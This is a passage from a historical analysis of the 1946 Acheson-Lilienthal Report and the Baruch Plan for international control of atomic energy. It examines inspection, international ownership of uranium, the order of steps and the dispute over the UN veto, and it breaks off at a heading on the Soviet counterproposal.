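The consultants objected to simply outlawing the bomb, which was many people's first reaction to Hiroshima, because a country preparing to generate atomic power would do most of the same things as a country preparing to make bombs. Both would mine and refine uranium, then enrich it or turn some of it into plutonium. If governments kept these industries and merely promised not to make weapons, their neighbours could rely only on that promise. A country could also build atomic bombs secretly and use them without warning, so a single broken promise might be fatal. The consultants expected fear of this to destroy confidence in the treaty, even among governments that intended to keep it.

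The Geneva Protocol of 1925 was a partial counterexample. It prohibited the use of chemical weapons and had no means of enforcement, yet the major powers largely refrained from using them in the Second World War, as Summerscales points out. But the protocol let countries keep chemical weapons, so any government considering a gas attack had to expect one in return. A promise to have no atomic bombs at all would remove that deterrent, because the first country to break it would face no one who could retaliate in kind.

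The consultants began by trying to make inspection work. They cited an estimate that a single nationally run diffusion plant, one type of factory for separating uranium-235, would need 300 inspectors. The inspectors would have to check meters and accounts, question people of every rank, and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, worked. The consultants thought Americans would find this as obnoxious as anybody else would.

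The consultants also doubted that the right people would become inspectors. They thought a job spent looking for evidence of bad faith would attract the sort of man who had joined the squads enforcing Prohibition in America. People who only inspected would also soon fall behind the people they were inspecting, and they could not search intelligently for a factory if they had never heard of the principle on which it worked.

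The consultants' fundamental objection to a ban policed by inspectors was that it would leave countries with a motive to break it. Each country would still be building up its own uranium supplies, plants and trained staff. Each would suspect the others of preparing for war, and that suspicion would be a reason to start a secret programme. More inspectors could not remove the suspicion, because their presence would remind everyone of it. The consultants concluded unanimously that leaving these industries to national governments and relying on inspection to police them offered no prospect of security.

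According to Wu, two members of Acheson's committee, Conant and Groves, worried that the draft played down inspection too much, and Conant considered free access for inspectors vital. Lilienthal agreed to changes, but the report remained negative about inspection. McCloy wondered whether the plan might be a way to change the Soviet Union's closed society. Acheson discouraged the idea because he did not think an agreement on atomic energy could resolve the wider differences between the two countries. Stimson had reached much the same view the previous September.

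### A single lawful owner

The consultants reasoned that national rivalry made inspection hopeless, so they proposed transferring the dangerous industries to an international body, the Atomic Development Authority. It would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, and operate every plant that made fissile material in quantity. No government or company could lawfully do any of these things.

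International ownership would change what an inspector had to prove. If a country may mine uranium but has promised to use atomic energy only for peaceful purposes, an inspector who finds a mine there must work out where the ore will eventually go, which may not be clear until it is too late. But if only the Authority may mine uranium, the country's mine is itself a violation. Barnard and colleagues called this a "red light" and pointed out that nobody would need to wait for evidence of the owner's intentions. The same reasoning applied to an unauthorised reactor or to interference with one of the Authority's plants. Other countries would learn of the danger at the beginning of a long industrial process and have time to respond.

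The idea looked practicable because uranium was the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction. Thorium could be converted into an explosive, but only by using a fairly large amount of uranium. Geologists believed that both elements occurred in high concentrations only under special conditions, so the Authority would have a limited area to watch. Summerscales quotes the historian Alex Wellerstein, who traces this approach to Oppenheimer's belief that control had to rest on something other than secrecy. Even a country that knew exactly how to make a bomb could not make one without uranium.

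Uranium turned out to be more common than people thought in 1946. According to Wu, a mining engineer on the American delegation to the UNAEC already doubted that an authority could manage all the sources. Explorers later found deposits where nobody had expected them. The consultants had allowed for some of this by proposing that the Authority survey continuously, keep the right to return to any region in light of new knowledge, and study how to extract uranium from poor ores. But each new source would have required more staff and more intrusion, and the scheme had originally been attractive because it would need little of either.

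International ownership would also make a hidden mine a clear violation once it was found, but someone would still have to find it. The consultants were inconsistent about how difficult this would be. In their chapter on the state of the science, they conceded that a country might conceal even a vast effort to make bombs, but they later wrote that the whole effort from mine to bomb should be impossible to hide. The United States had just spent three years hiding such an effort from most of the world, although not from Soviet spies.

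The plan relied on well-informed people, who would be in every country for other reasons, to detect secret activity. The Authority's geologists would be prospecting, its engineers running power plants and advising local ones, and its scientists visiting national laboratories. As a supplier of power, the Authority could also watch for the very large electricity demand of a secret separation plant. If its staff suspected a site they had no right to enter, they might take their evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could ask the government concerned to admit them. The consultants thought sovereign states would tolerate this limited procedure. It depended on the government's consent, but a refusal would at least have been informative.

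The Authority was also supposed to be a good place to work. It would develop atomic power and produce materials for medicine, and the consultants hoped it would attract able young people as the airlines had. Its staff would also be the only people in the world who could lawfully study atomic explosives. The consultants reasoned that without this research, the Authority would not recognise new ways to make a bomb.

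The consultants suggested that a United Nations organ, perhaps the Security Council, might oversee the Authority roughly as congressional committees oversee American agencies. They also wanted a staff drawn from many countries and a charter defining the Authority's powers. This is a thin account of how to restrain such a powerful organisation, and it would not reassure anyone who shared Pettit's concern about domination by international agencies. The consultants' excuse was that a detailed charter written by Americans alone would have no validity.

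### Dangerous activities, safe activities and "denatured" material

The consultants rejected a complete international monopoly of atomic energy. They thought it would be hard to live under, would disrupt American industry, and would bring back some of the irritation and deceit they associated with inspection. They therefore had to separate dangerous activities from the rest. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* calls an activity dangerous if it solves any one of three problems: obtaining the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of suitable quality, or making these into a weapon. A plant also counts as dangerous if its operators could solve one of those problems by altering it slightly.

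| Activity | Who could carry it out | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | The Authority only | Provides the raw material |
| Enriching uranium | The Authority only | Produces uranium-235 |
| Running reactors that make plutonium, and plants that extract it | The Authority only | Produces plutonium |
| Research on atomic explosives | The Authority only | Helps to turn material into weapons |
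| Using radioactive tracers in science, medicine and industry | Anyone | Contributes nothing to a weapon |
| Running small research reactors | Countries and their institutions, under licence | Too little material, and in an unsuitable form |
| Running power reactors on denatured fuel | Countries and their industries, under licence and supervision | Diverting the fuel would be conspicuous and slow |

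The last category was the most doubtful, and it depended on denaturing, which meant mixing the explosive material with another isotope of the same element. As with natural uranium, ordinary chemistry could not separate the two. The mixture would still work in a reactor, but the consultants said that no method then known would make an effective bomb from it. A country that seized the fuel of one denatured power reactor might need two or three years to turn it into a small number of weapons.

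Readers found this claim exciting. Time treated it as central to the report and said the plan's effectiveness depended on it. Few readers could judge whether it was true, because the government kept the technical details secret. Groves assembled a group of scientists to consider the question, and the US State Department (1946) released their statement on 9 April. All twelve signatories, including Oppenheimer and Thomas, had worked on the bomb project.

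The scientists said that denaturing could not provide adequate safety by itself and that the report had never claimed it could. To remove the added isotope, a country would need separation plants of the same general type as those at Oak Ridge, though smaller. Building them and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years. But a country might already have such plants, and unless others could be reasonably sure it did not, they would be unwise to count on even a year. The scientists also said that in some cases a country could still make a weapon from denatured material, but the weapon would be much less effective.

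They presented this as a clarification, but the last point was a retreat from the March report, which had described denatured material as unusable by known methods. Wu wrote in 1972 that nobody had yet demonstrated denaturing in practice, and cited it as a case of scientific advisers' forecasts failing to meet diplomats' needs. That verdict is a little harsh for uranium. Most power reactors now run on uranium with only a few per cent uranium-235, which nobody can make into a bomb without enriching it further. Denaturing works much less well for plutonium.

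The plan would not have collapsed without denaturing, though Time thought it would. The Authority would still have owned the mines and the dangerous plants, and an unauthorised mine would still have been a warning. But countries that wanted their own atomic industries would have lost much of what the plan had promised them. The consultants originally estimated that each kilowatt from a safe reactor would require about one from a dangerous reactor, so the Authority would already have controlled roughly half of all atomic power. If denaturing proved unreliable, it would have had to control more.

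### Spreading the plants among countries

An international authority would have to build its plants on some country's territory, and it would have no army capable of defending them against that country. The consultants thought that a United Nations guard could be little more than a token. They relied instead on strategic balance. If one country seized the plants and stockpiles on its territory, other countries would have similar ones within reach. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* estimated that a country that seized a plant would need at least a year to produce enough weapons to affect the outcome of a war. The authority would also keep its stocks of dangerous material small and denature them where it could.

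The consultants explained this proposal from the point of view of other countries. As long as all the important plants were in the United States, they wrote, other countries' only security against atomic attack was American good intentions or secret programmes of their own. These countries might fear the United States "according to their own outlook", and they would feel safer only when the Authority had built similar plants on their soil. Kennan would later ask governments to recognise this kind of fear in others.

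To keep a balance between countries, the dangerous plants would be distributed according to security rather than economic need, so some would go to places with plenty of coal or water power. The host country could choose the exact site, however, and the Authority would hand over the electricity at the plant for the country to distribute as it liked. The consultants suggested competitive bidding for the safe power plants. Countries with few other sources of energy would presumably bid the most.

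It is less clear who would be balanced against whom. The consultants promised that no major power need feel insecure, but a small country without a plant would have nothing to seize when its neighbour seized one. It would be warned, but would then have to depend on allies. A balance between countries could also leave alliances unbalanced. If the Authority had built identical plants in the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union, a collapse of the United Nations would probably have left the Soviet Union with one plant against three. Moscow would have had good reason to insist on a balance between alliances, but Britain and France would have been unlikely to agree to give up their own plants because the Americans had one.

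The distribution would also have put more countries within a year or so of a bomb than in 1946. The consultants accepted this because they thought national programmes would eventually produce the same result without warning or international staff. Someone who expected the monopoly to last twenty years, as Groves did, would have found the exchange much less attractive.

### Section IV and the transition

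In their first draft, the consultants proposed starting with a survey of raw materials but wrote almost nothing else about how to get from the American monopoly to international ownership. Acheson's committee insisted that they write more. In Wu's account, Bush argued that if America gave up the bomb in a single step while its soldiers were going home, the Soviet Union would have the stronger forces. The Army had discharged nearly seven million people by April 1946. Groves wanted the stages to be as explicit as possible, to show Americans where they would stand if another country double-crossed them. Acheson thought the first stage would test other countries' good faith and that the United States should stop there if they failed.

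The consultants were unhappy about this. They agreed that the change had to come in orderly steps, but they thought it bad tactics to write distrust into the proposal and to make it look like an American product. They also expected somebody else to write the section if they refused, so they wrote it themselves. The resulting Section IV is addressed much more obviously to Americans than the rest of the report.

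The Acheson–Lilienthal Report begins by conceding that the American monopoly would fade within five to twenty years. Any form of international control would probably end it sooner, because the Authority would need American knowledge and eventually American plants. The United States would therefore be giving up the remaining years of an advantage it was going to lose. This argument was useful at home, but it limited how much gratitude the United States could expect abroad.

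The consultants then separated the steps that the plan required in a certain order from those whose order governments could choose. Control of raw materials had to come first. Until the Authority knew where the uranium was and had the sole right to mine it, an unauthorised mine would not be a clear warning, and nobody could be confident about the later stages. They added that early control would reduce the need for more burdensome inspection. The Authority should also start its own research, permit the use of tracers and small reactors, and perhaps set up a system to record what the American production plants were doing.

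Almost everything else was open to negotiation. The charter might forbid a certain step until a fixed number of years had passed, or until the Authority certified that it had satisfactory control of raw materials. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* gives no date for transferring or closing any American plant, bomb or stockpile. The covering letter from Acheson's committee comes closest to setting out a sequence.

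| Point in the process | What the United States would disclose | What the Authority would take over |
|---|---|---|
| Talks in the UNAEC and ratification | Enough theory to judge whether the plan could work | Nothing |
| Governments establish the Authority | Most of the remaining scientific knowledge | Raw materials first |
| The Authority is ready for industrial production | Industrial know-how | Production of fissile material |
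| The Authority is ready for research on explosives | How to build a bomb | Control of explosives |

The committee thought the first disclosures could save a rival a year only if that rival could build a bomb in five years without them. It seriously doubted that any country except Britain or Canada could work that fast.

Barnard and colleagues had a second reason to think the United States would lose little by these disclosures. In December 1945 seven senior scientists from the bomb project had sorted its secrets into three classes. They wanted to publish the first class at once and the second eventually, even without international control, because continued secrecy was slowing American science. They wanted to keep the third class secret until effective control existed. The UNAEC needed nothing from the third class and only about a third of the second. The United States would therefore be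 offering information that its own advisers already thought it should release, so the disclosure was safe but not much of a concession.

Later disclosures would demand more of the United States. Once governments had agreed on the stages, it would have to supply each type of information in full when the Authority needed it. The consultants warned that too much caution might prevent the Authority from ever starting work. The obligation to disclose would have limited the American government's freedom to delay once it had ratified the charter.

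The committee was more cautious about the bombs themselves. It wrote in its letter that the plan would require the United States to stop making them at some stage, though not when it proposed the plan, nor necessarily when the Authority began work. That decision would depend on American security and constitutional processes. Under Section IV, the existing plants would remain in the United States throughout the transition, so if the plan broke down, Americans would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". Over time, this position would depend less on secrecy and more on physical assets.

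### Who would carry the risk

The plan was very generous in its final terms. The United States would surrender its bombs, plants, materials and secrets, and no country would own such things again. But the only early step would be disclosing the theory, and the plan set no date for surrendering the bombs. Other governments would have given up assets they hoped to acquire in exchange for a later handover by the United States.

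Other states would have to disclose information sooner. Foreign geologists would survey their territory, and the Authority would take over their uranium. This would have been a large concession for the Soviet Union, although a smaller one than accepting a system that depended entirely on inspection. The Authority would also control American mines and ore, and it might record what American plants produced. Even so, the plan could outlaw uranium mining by the Soviet state while still allowing the United States to make bombs.

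The plan partly settled who would decide when each stage was complete. The charter would set the stages and the Authority might certify them, so the United States would not necessarily judge its own performance. The consultants did not say who would punish a country that broke the rules. Some of them considered this a political question for the Security Council, and Wu reports that they expected that a violation would probably lead to war. Lilienthal and Acheson accepted that the plan was only a warning device. Bernard Baruch, whom Truman chose to present the American proposal, thought this was inadequate and added penalties that no country could veto.

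Other countries would gain access to radioactive tracers, research reactors and eventually nuclear power, and the American monopoly would end. These were substantial benefits for a country with no prospect of its own bomb, but one that expected to have a bomb within five years would find them less attractive because it could end the monopoly by itself.

The plan was weakest on the fifth question, about breakdown. The consultants required, among other conditions, that if the plan failed, "any nation such as the United States" should still be relatively secure compared with any other. Strategic balance would have met that condition for the major powers once the plants had spread, but during the transition only the United States would have been protected.

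If the Authority had started work in 1947 and collapsed in 1949, a Soviet Union that had kept its word would have stopped its own bomb programme for two years and shown its uranium deposits to an international staff that included Americans. In return, it would have received some scientific knowledge and perhaps some industrial know-how. The United States would have kept its plants and might have had two more years' production of bombs. The breakdown would have left the Americans further ahead than if there had been no agreement. A Soviet government that had cheated would have done better than one that had complied, and the American government would have had little to fear from letting the plan fail early.

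Some of this was unavoidable. Nobody could have moved Hanford to the Soviet Union, and the Authority would have needed years to build plants abroad. The United States was the only country with an arsenal to give up, and if it had destroyed its bombs at the outset, it would have had no atomic protection against a country that secretly built its own. Bush's point about Soviet armies was also fair. A government with a duty to its citizens could reasonably insist on keeping what it had until there was evidence that the new system worked.

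That argument justifies keeping the existing bombs and plants, but it is a much weaker justification for an open-ended freedom to make more bombs while other countries stopped trying to make their first. Four months earlier, Bush and Groves had suggested storing new explosive material as bars instead of assembling it into bombs, but the covering letter they both signed in March did not mention the idea. On this point, the assurance to Americans went further than prudence required and left other states to bear the risk.

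The consultants' reply was that the order and timing of the steps "may be decisive for the acceptability" of control but would not affect whether it could operate. Many schedules would lead to the same working system, and the choice between them was a political question outside their subject. They also said that the precautions needed to preserve American advantages should depend on how seriously other countries negotiated. Their plan allowed a quick schedule, an early halt to bomb production, or an early start on a plant in the Soviet Union. The promise of a favourable position described the result of any schedule that a government was likely to accept, and it did not commit the United States to prolonging the transition.

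This is correct about the finished system. If the Authority owned every mine and dangerous plant in 1960, it would make no difference whether the United States had given up its last bomb in 1948 or 1958. But the consultants had argued against inspection on the grounds that suspicion drives governments to start secret programmes. A long transition in which one country kept making bombs would create that suspicion just when the Authority most needed honest information about uranium. The timing could therefore affect whether the system ever worked, and the consultants had left it to American and Soviet negotiators, who trusted each other much less than the five consultants trusted one another.

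## The Baruch Plan: punishment, the veto and the order of steps

On 18 March 1946, the day after Acheson's committee sent the consultants' report to Byrnes, Truman named Bernard Baruch as the American representative on the UNAEC. Baruch was a 75-year-old financier who had advised presidents of both parties. According to Wu, the administration chose him for his political standing, because many members of Congress were reluctant to release atomic information. The chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee promised to confirm Baruch without a hearing once his committee had written assurance that the United States would disclose nothing without safeguards and make no agreement without the consent of Congress.

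This was a sensible reason for choosing him, since a treaty that the Senate rejected would have been worthless. It also meant that Truman could not easily overrule him. Baruch resented the publication of the consultants' report, which he thought reduced him to a "messenger boy", and he was satisfied only when talks with Truman and Byrnes persuaded him that his views would count. His advisers included the bankers John Hancock and Ferdinand Eberstadt and a mining engineer, Fred Searls. He asked the consultants and Acheson's committee to stay on, but they declined, partly because they wanted to be free to oppose him openly. Baruch and his advisers, who had not designed the plan, were therefore in charge of it for the next ten weeks.

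### The case for punishment

Baruch's main objection to the March report was that it offered only a warning and did not specify how other countries should respond if one seized a plant.

Oppenheimer discussed the problem at Baruch's home on 5 April. According to Hancock's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Oppenheimer thought the proposed system was incompatible with the existing Soviet system, and suggested making an honourable proposal to find out whether the Soviets were willing to cooperate. He was confident that Americans would act quickly if a foreign country broke the rules. Hancock did not share this confidence, and wrote that other countries had failed to prepare in the 1930s even though everyone knew Germany and Japan were rearming. He thought it would put a great strain on Americans to attack a country with atomic bombs merely because it had broken an agreement, and he called this the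 crux of the issue.

Hancock had found a real gap in the March report, because a warning is useless if nobody acts on it. But treaty penalties might not have filled that gap, since a public that would not fight when it saw evidence of a violation might not fight because of a clause either. Wu says that the people who wrote the March report unanimously opposed penalties when they met Baruch's team, because they believed penalties were unworkable in the politics of the time and absolute security was unattainable. Baruch replied that the warning might be as short as three months.

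Baruch originally suggested to Byrnes that the UNAEC might work towards abolishing all weapons, because he believed only total disarmament could guarantee safety. Byrnes called this a serious mistake, and a senator told Baruch to "stick to his knitting". Wu suggests that Baruch may have insisted on strict penalties partly to make up for losing this larger project. This is a guess about his motives, but it would explain why he talked so much about ending war in a speech about atomic energy.

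Truman took Baruch's side. The U.S. Department of State's *United States policy at the United Nations* lists a memorandum that Truman sent Baruch on 7 June, a week before the speech, and Wu reports that the president approved both the penalties and the removal of the veto over them. According to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, Truman believed that the world could have avoided the Second World War if Stimson, as Secretary of State when Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, had been able to threaten force. He concluded that a veto would leave the Security Council just as powerless against a Soviet violation.

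Dwight Eisenhower and Chester Nimitz, who headed the Army and the Navy, doubted that penalties would be effective or acceptable, while Carl Spaatz of the Army Air Forces supported them. Wu notes that their answers did not influence the policy.

### The speech beside the March report

Baruch addressed the opening session of the UNAEC on 14 June. His speech, *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), follows parts of the March report closely and departs from others.

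| Subject | Consultants' report, March | Baruch's speech, June |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium and thorium | The Authority owns or leases useful deposits and does all the mining | The Authority brings supplies under its "dominion", in a form that varies with the deposit |
| Plants that make fissile material | The Authority owns and runs them | The Authority manages them and owns what they produce |
| Research on atomic explosives | The Authority only | Unchanged |
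| Location of plants and stockpiles | Spread among countries | Unchanged |
| Denatured fuel | Safe enough for supervised national power plants | Still available, but the public has overestimated its safety |
| Early priority | Control of raw materials | Unchanged |
| End of American bomb production | At some stage, possibly the outset | After control is working and punishments are in place |
| Response to violations | Not specified | Punishment, with no veto to protect the violator |

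Later accounts sometimes attribute to Baruch features that he inherited. Summerscales writes that Baruch added mandatory inspection, but *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* had already said that inspection had "a proper and essential place" in the Authority's work. Baruch did widen inspection. The consultants had thought that the Authority might need a court's help to enter a suspicious site, but Baruch asked for adequate access for all its qualified representatives.

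Baruch also inherited the decision to start with uranium from Oppenheimer and Lilienthal, so any complaint that this order was unfair to the Soviet Union applies to them as well.

Baruch's changes to mining and ownership have attracted less attention than his remarks on the veto, but they affected how well the plan would work. He wanted to interfere as little as possible with existing private, corporate and state arrangements, and he let control of each type of deposit depend on its geology and economics. This was realistic about ores that companies mined mainly for other metals, but it weakened the consultants' best idea, which was to make any national uranium mine a violation in itself. If some owners could keep their mines under licence, the Authority would have to check where the ore went, which would take more of the intrusive inspection that the consultants had tried to avoid.

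The speech listed five offences:

1. possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally;
2. possessing or separating material suitable for a bomb illegally;
3. seizing a plant or other property that the Authority owned or licensed;
4. wilfully interfering with the Authority's activities;
5. creating or running dangerous projects without a licence or in breach of one.

In his speech, Baruch specified the offences but left the penalties to be as serious "as the nations may wish", and he ruled out a veto without proposing another voting rule. The speech therefore does not support the statement in *The Manhattan Project* that he set specific penalties for violations and wanted a simple majority to decide on them. Baruch also mentioned that the United Nations could punish individuals, as the Allies were doing at Nuremberg. That would have allowed a response short of war, although the Allies could try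 German leaders only because they had already conquered Germany.

### "Heavy obligations" and "winning weapons"

Baruch told the UNAEC that Americans recognised the "heavy obligations" that came with having the bomb and being able to make more. He said as clearly as any American official did that possession itself creates duties. He was also more specific than Truman, who spoke of a sacred trust. Baruch said the United States would contribute fully to effective control. Once an adequate system was operating, with punishments in place, countries would stop making bombs, dispose of existing ones under the treaty, and give the Authority full information on how to produce atomic energy.

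Baruch offered to halt production and destroy the bombs only once the Authority was operating effectively. Wu summarises the condition as the Authority being established, which would have been easier to satisfy, because an Authority could exist for years before anyone agreed that it was effective. The March letter from Acheson's committee had left open the possibility of stopping production at the outset, but Baruch ruled that out.

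Later in the speech he explained why. A country giving up "any winning weapons" needed "more than words to reassure it". It needed a guarantee of safety against anyone who broke the atomic rules, against users of gas and biological weapons, and perhaps "against war itself".

The first part of this condition follows from Kennan's view of government. An American president could not responsibly exchange the bomb for signatures, and the memory of naval disarmament before Pearl Harbor convinced voters of this more effectively than Baruch could. The rest of the condition was much less reasonable, because no treaty about uranium could guarantee an end to war. A government that took it literally would conclude that the Americans never meant to disarm. Baruch probably intended it as an aspiration, since his numbered proposals deal only with atomic energy, but it was careless to say it to an audience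 that included the Soviet delegate.

Other governments could apply Baruch's principle to themselves. The Soviet Union had no bomb to relinquish, but Baruch was asking it to give up its best chance of getting one. In return it would get an American promise to disarm once control was effective, and until then it would have only words to reassure it.

Truman was blunter in his private instructions to Baruch, writing in July that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that the rest of the world could not arm against it. Baruch made a similar argument in an October speech, quoted by Wu, in which he asked why America alone should make sacrifices through unilateral disarmament. Both men were answering the demand that the United States destroy its bombs before any system of control existed. They had a strong case against that demand, because if the United States had complied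 and another country had cheated, that country would have had the world's only atomic weapons.

But Truman's argument does not show that the United States had to keep making bombs while it negotiated. It could have kept the bombs it had and stopped making more. No system could have met his standard either, so if Truman really intended to wait until he was sure that other countries could not arm, he would have waited indefinitely. The consultants had claimed only that everyone would see other countries arming, not that those countries would be unable to do it.

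He sounded more flexible in public. At a press conference on 20 June, according to the transcript at the Truman Library (1946), he endorsed all the provisions in Baruch's proposal. But when a reporter asked whether he was adamant, he said of course there would be negotiation and the two sides might reach agreement.

### Who would show what, and when

Baruch gave no timetable. He said the charter should either fix the stages or set out how to move from one to the next. His speech, together with the letter at the front of Barnard and colleagues' report, implies roughly this sequence.

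| Step | The United States has revealed or surrendered | The United States still holds | The Soviet Union has revealed or surrendered | The Soviet Union still holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talks in the UNAEC | Enough theory to judge the plan | Bombs, plants, know-how and uranium | Only what it chooses to reveal | Secrecy about its research and uranium |
| The Authority exists and takes control of raw materials | Most remaining science; control of its uranium | Bombs, plants, know-how, and freedom to make more bombs | The location and control of its uranium; access for the Authority's staff | Its armies, scientists and factories |
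| The Authority takes over production of fissile material | Industrial know-how; control of Oak Ridge and Hanford | Finished bombs and their design | Any production plants of its own | Its armies and scientists |
| Control and punishments are fully effective | Bomb production, existing bombs and their design | Experienced staff; the Authority's plants on its soil | Nothing more | Its armies; the Authority's plants on its soil |

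The second step was the most dangerous for the Soviet Union, as Henry Wallace, the Commerce Secretary, explained in a letter to Truman on 23 July. He wrote that the Soviet Union's only two cards were American ignorance of its progress in atomic research and of its uranium and thorium. The United States held bombs, working plants, long-range bombers and distant air bases, yet it was asking the Soviets to show both their cards at once and would then decide whether to go on with the game. Wallace asked how Americans would feel if the positions were reversed, and he urged Truman to negotiate a treaty with a definite sequence of events.

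Truman had asked for the letter. In a diary note of 17 September, published by the Truman Library (1946), he recalled telling his morning conference that he had received "a great political document", and he passed it on to Byrnes. The Commerce Department released the letter that week because it seemed likely to leak. *Wallace Again*, a report from the time on Papers Past, says that Wallace favoured seeking an accord even if the Soviets preferred to stall until they had caught up. Truman demanded Wallace's resignation on 20 September, amid a wider quarrel over policy towards the Soviet Union.

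Baruch was furious. He and Wallace met but could not agree on a correction. On 2 October Baruch told a press conference that Wallace's account of the plan was either misinformation or "complete distortion". Wallace replied that Baruch's "stern and inflexible" position had created the impasse, according to an editor's note to the *Telephone Message from Bernard Baruch for Eleanor Roosevelt*.

Baruch was at least right that the United States had not claimed the right to decide by itself, after seeing the Soviet cards, whether to continue. His speech said that the charter would govern the stages, and an American memorandum of early July added that the charter should state when, and under what conditions, countries would outlaw atomic weapons. The UNAEC's first report, which drew largely on American proposals, later recommended that the UNAEC itself decide when each stage was complete. This would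 have reassured Moscow only a little, because Washington could usually count on a majority there. Congress had also kept some control. Three days after Wallace wrote his letter, it passed the Atomic Energy Act, which prohibited exchanges of industrial information with other countries until Congress declared that effective safeguards existed.

Wallace's point about the cards still holds after this correction. The Soviet Union would reveal its uranium early and the United States would surrender its bombs late, whoever ruled on the stages. Information about Soviet uranium had military as well as bargaining value, since a country facing atomic bombers has reason to hide its mines and laboratories. Hancock's note records Oppenheimer saying it was important to learn what the Russians had and what they planned. An honest survey of uranium would have supplied some of that intelligence, whatever the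 surveyors intended.

Two points support the order. As the consultants had argued, a survey of uranium had to come early in any plan of this kind. The United States would also have revealed a secret of its own. Summerscales describes how it kept the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo, the source of the world's richest uranium ore, so secret that the mine disappeared from maps. Control of that ore was a substantial part of the American lead.

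But neither point explains why American production had to continue during the survey. The treaty could have required the United States to stop making bombs on the day foreign geologists entered the Soviet Union. American leaders would have kept every bomb they had, and Soviet leaders would have received something visible in exchange for their secrets. Bush and Groves had suggested a similar restraint the previous November. Wallace asked for a treaty with such dates or conditions, but the American delegation never specified any.

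### Would a veto have mattered?

The United States had itself wanted the veto when diplomats drafted the UN Charter. Wu quotes the historian Ruth Russell, who found that American officials had looked for ways to let the Security Council override a permanent member. They gave up because the administration would not let the UN order American forces into an unknown future conflict without American consent. A year later, Baruch asked the Soviet Union to accept a risk on atomic energy that the United States had refused to accept in general.

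Baruch argued that atomic weapons were different because they left little time to respond. A country that seized one of the Authority's plants might make a bomb in twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. "The bomb does not wait upon debate," he said. He stressed that he wanted to remove the veto only for this purpose. The Americans later argued that this would not undermine the unanimity of the great powers, since each would have freely accepted the exception by signing the treaty.

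Acheson thought that the language of swift and certain punishment added nothing to the treaty and would probably prevent the Soviets from accepting it. If a great power broke the agreement, only war could stop it. Other countries would decide whether to fight based on how they judged the danger, and a Soviet veto would not stop them. The newspaper columnist Walter Lippmann also argued that a veto would mean little once the treaty had collapsed. On this view, Baruch was risking the whole agreement for a legal power that nobody would need.

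The American delegation soon supplied evidence for this view. Its third memorandum to the UNAEC, in July, cited Article 51 of the Charter, which recognises a right of individual or collective self-defence against armed attack. No permanent member can veto the use of that right in advance. The memorandum suggested that the atomic treaty might define "armed attack" broadly enough to include some preparations for an atomic strike. Under that definition, other countries could have responded to the seizure of a plant without waiting for the Council, and the veto could have stayed as it was.

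This alternative had its own dangers. A state could have called a minor dispute at a reactor an armed attack and bombed its neighbour. A Council vote, even without a veto, would at least have required a government to persuade others first. Baruch's rule would also have helped when the violator was a smaller country with a powerful friend. If a Soviet ally had seized a plant, Moscow could have vetoed UN approval for any action against that ally. Several governments that would have joined a UN operation might have stayed out of a war without UN approval.

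Baruch's argument about speed is weaker. A country would need months to turn a seized plant into weapons, while the Council can vote in an afternoon. He himself remarked that presumably no country would start a war with only one bomb. The veto could have prevented UN action altogether, even with five years' warning.

The new rule exposed the Soviet Union much more than the United States, although both would have lost their veto over punishment. Most Council members leaned towards Washington. Some offences were also so vague that a hostile majority could have called almost any quarrel between local officials and foreign inspectors "willful interference". Most importantly, only the United States would have had atomic bombs during the transition. American bombers could have enforced a punishment against the Soviet Union, but no one could have enforced one against the United States, even if the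 Council had voted for it.

Bernhard Bechhoefer, a former State Department official whom Wu cites, believed that the proposal made Moscow think the Americans had decided to attack the basis of the postwar settlement, which assumed that the great powers would act together. He also thought it let the Soviets oppose the plan "for the wrong reason". They could defend the Charter instead of explaining why they objected to foreign inspectors and international ownership.

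Wu adds that Baruch's rigidity may have wasted an opportunity in 1947, when a Soviet amendment would have let the control body take some decisions by majority vote. But Baruch himself cannot have refused to explore it, because he had left the job on 4 January, according to a note to Truman's *Letter Accepting Resignation* (1947). By then his position had become American policy, and it remained so after he left.

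### Fairness, credibility and acceptability

In that letter Truman told Baruch that the UNAEC's vote of ten to nothing, with two abstentions, was a tribute to the fairness of the American proposal. But the countries that voted for the plan were friendly to the United States and faced less risk from the order of steps than the Soviet Union did, so their approval is weak evidence that the plan was fair to the Soviet Union.

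Baruch made the offer less fair, though not by as much as his critics tended to suggest. The uneven distribution of risk came mainly from the March report, which already left giving up the bombs until last and promised Americans a favourable position if the plan broke down. Baruch ruled out an early halt to production and added punishments that, for several years, only the United States would have been strong enough to inflict. Ruling out the halt did more harm, because it removed the easiest concession the Americans could have made and added very little to their safety, since they would have kept their existing bombs anyway.

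Baruch hoped that penalties would make governments confident that someone would act on a violation. Penalties could do this only if governments were prepared to go to war, and Hancock's doubts about American willingness to do so applied just as much after the speech as before it. The looser rules on mining also made violations harder to recognise. The June plan was probably no better than the March one at detecting and stopping a secret bomb programme, and may have been slightly worse.

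The American promise to disarm also became harder to believe because it now depended on more conditions. Time reported in May that American officials regarded the bomb as a restraint on Soviet power politics and meant to "wait & see", and Zaidi and Dafoe judge that by the middle of 1946 the administration had given up whatever hope it had in international control. An administration that thought this way had little reason to seek terms that would be easier to accept. Summerscales quotes Oppenheimer's later description of the plan as "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement".

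The demand on the veto did the most obvious damage by making the plan harder to accept. Washington could have dropped the demand without giving up a bomb, a plant or an inspector, and other countries would have kept their right of self-defence. A better American offer in June 1946 would have left the veto alone, kept the early survey of uranium, and stopped bomb production when the survey began. Stalin might have rejected that too, since it still required him to admit foreign inspectors, but he would have been refusing openness itself and could not have said that he was defending the UN Charter.

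## The Soviet counterproposal and why no agreement was reached

On 19 June 1946, five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a short treaty that reversed the American order of steps. Governments would outlaw the atomic bomb first and settle the details of control later. The two sides argued about that order until the Soviet Union had its own bomb.

### Gromyko's draft convention

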